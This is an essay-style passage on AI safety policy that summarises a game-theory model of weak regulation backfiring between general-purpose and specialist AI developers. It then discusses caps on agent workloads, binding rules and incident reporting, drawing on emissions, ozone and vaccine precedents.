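Rules can stop companies from using up a safety gain, but they can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product in turn and share the revenue. A generalist makes a general-purpose AI model and does some safety work on it. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and can do more safety work.

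In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, *s*, because customers pay more for a safer product. The generalist contributes *x* of that safety and the specialist contributes the rest. Each company's cost is the square of what it contributes. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

generalist: *s*/2 − *x*²

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *x*)².

Without regulation, the generalist and the specialist each contribute 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, the product already meets the rule. But the generalist can now stop doing safety work, knowing that the specialist must either make up the difference or give up the product.

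| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| model must reach 0.5 and product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weaker rule can do more damage. With a minimum of 0.38, the generalist still does better by contributing nothing, and final safety falls to 0.38. If the minimum is much lower, the generalist prefers to contribute as it would without the rule. A minimum of 0.5 or higher can't backfire, because the product then has to be at least as safe as it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire.

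In this example, regulating both companies doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Without a rule, the companies could have promised each other to do the same amount of work, but the specialist, which moves last, would have earned more by breaking its promise. Regulation makes the promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies ask for it.

The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly, and it leaves out competition between generalists. Nobody has shown that a real AI law has had this effect. But the mechanism is plausible and is a good reason to be wary of regulating only the uses of AI and not the underlying models, especially if the required standard is lower than what companies already do.

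### Ways to keep a safety gain

The most direct protection against expanded use is a cap. A 1990 American law limited the total sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit, rather than just the amount per unit of fuel, so burning more coal could not cancel out the benefit of cleaner chimneys. Emissions have since fallen by more than 90 percent, although cheap natural gas and later rules account for much of the drop. A company could similarly cap the number of tasks its AI agents do. If a monitor stops 90 percent of serious failures and the agents do no more than five times as many tasks of the same kind, the total number of serious failures will still fall by at least half.

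AI companies have tried only loose versions of this, mostly by choice. Examples include OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's 14-day wait. Amodei's longer wait, which would be required by law, and Larsen and Dean's limit on computing power are only proposals. None of these measures limits how much work AI agents do.

A cap works better if it binds everyone. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, for example, made it hard for a company to escape the rules by moving abroad. No comparable treaty covers AI, but the European Union's AI Act puts duties on both developers of general-purpose models and companies that build risky products with them. This is roughly the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues' model supports. California's SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest models, never became law.

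Reporting side effects can save a safety measure that turns out to have a flaw. In 1998, American doctors began giving babies a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Within a year they had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. The government suspended the vaccine, the manufacturer withdrew it, and companies tested each of its successors on more than 60,000 babies. But reports of side effects are useful only if someone also counts the benefits. Rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poor countries, where the withdrawn vaccine might have saved far more babies than it harmed.

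Without a duty to publish, bad results often go unpublished. About two-thirds of the harmful results that Welsh and Rocque found came from unpublished studies. Incident reporting is the protection governments have gone furthest in applying to AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical ones. But a list of incidents doesn't include how many tasks the AI completed safely, so it can't show whether harm per use is rising or falling. Neither law specifically requires companies to report when a better monitor leads them to give their agents more freedom.
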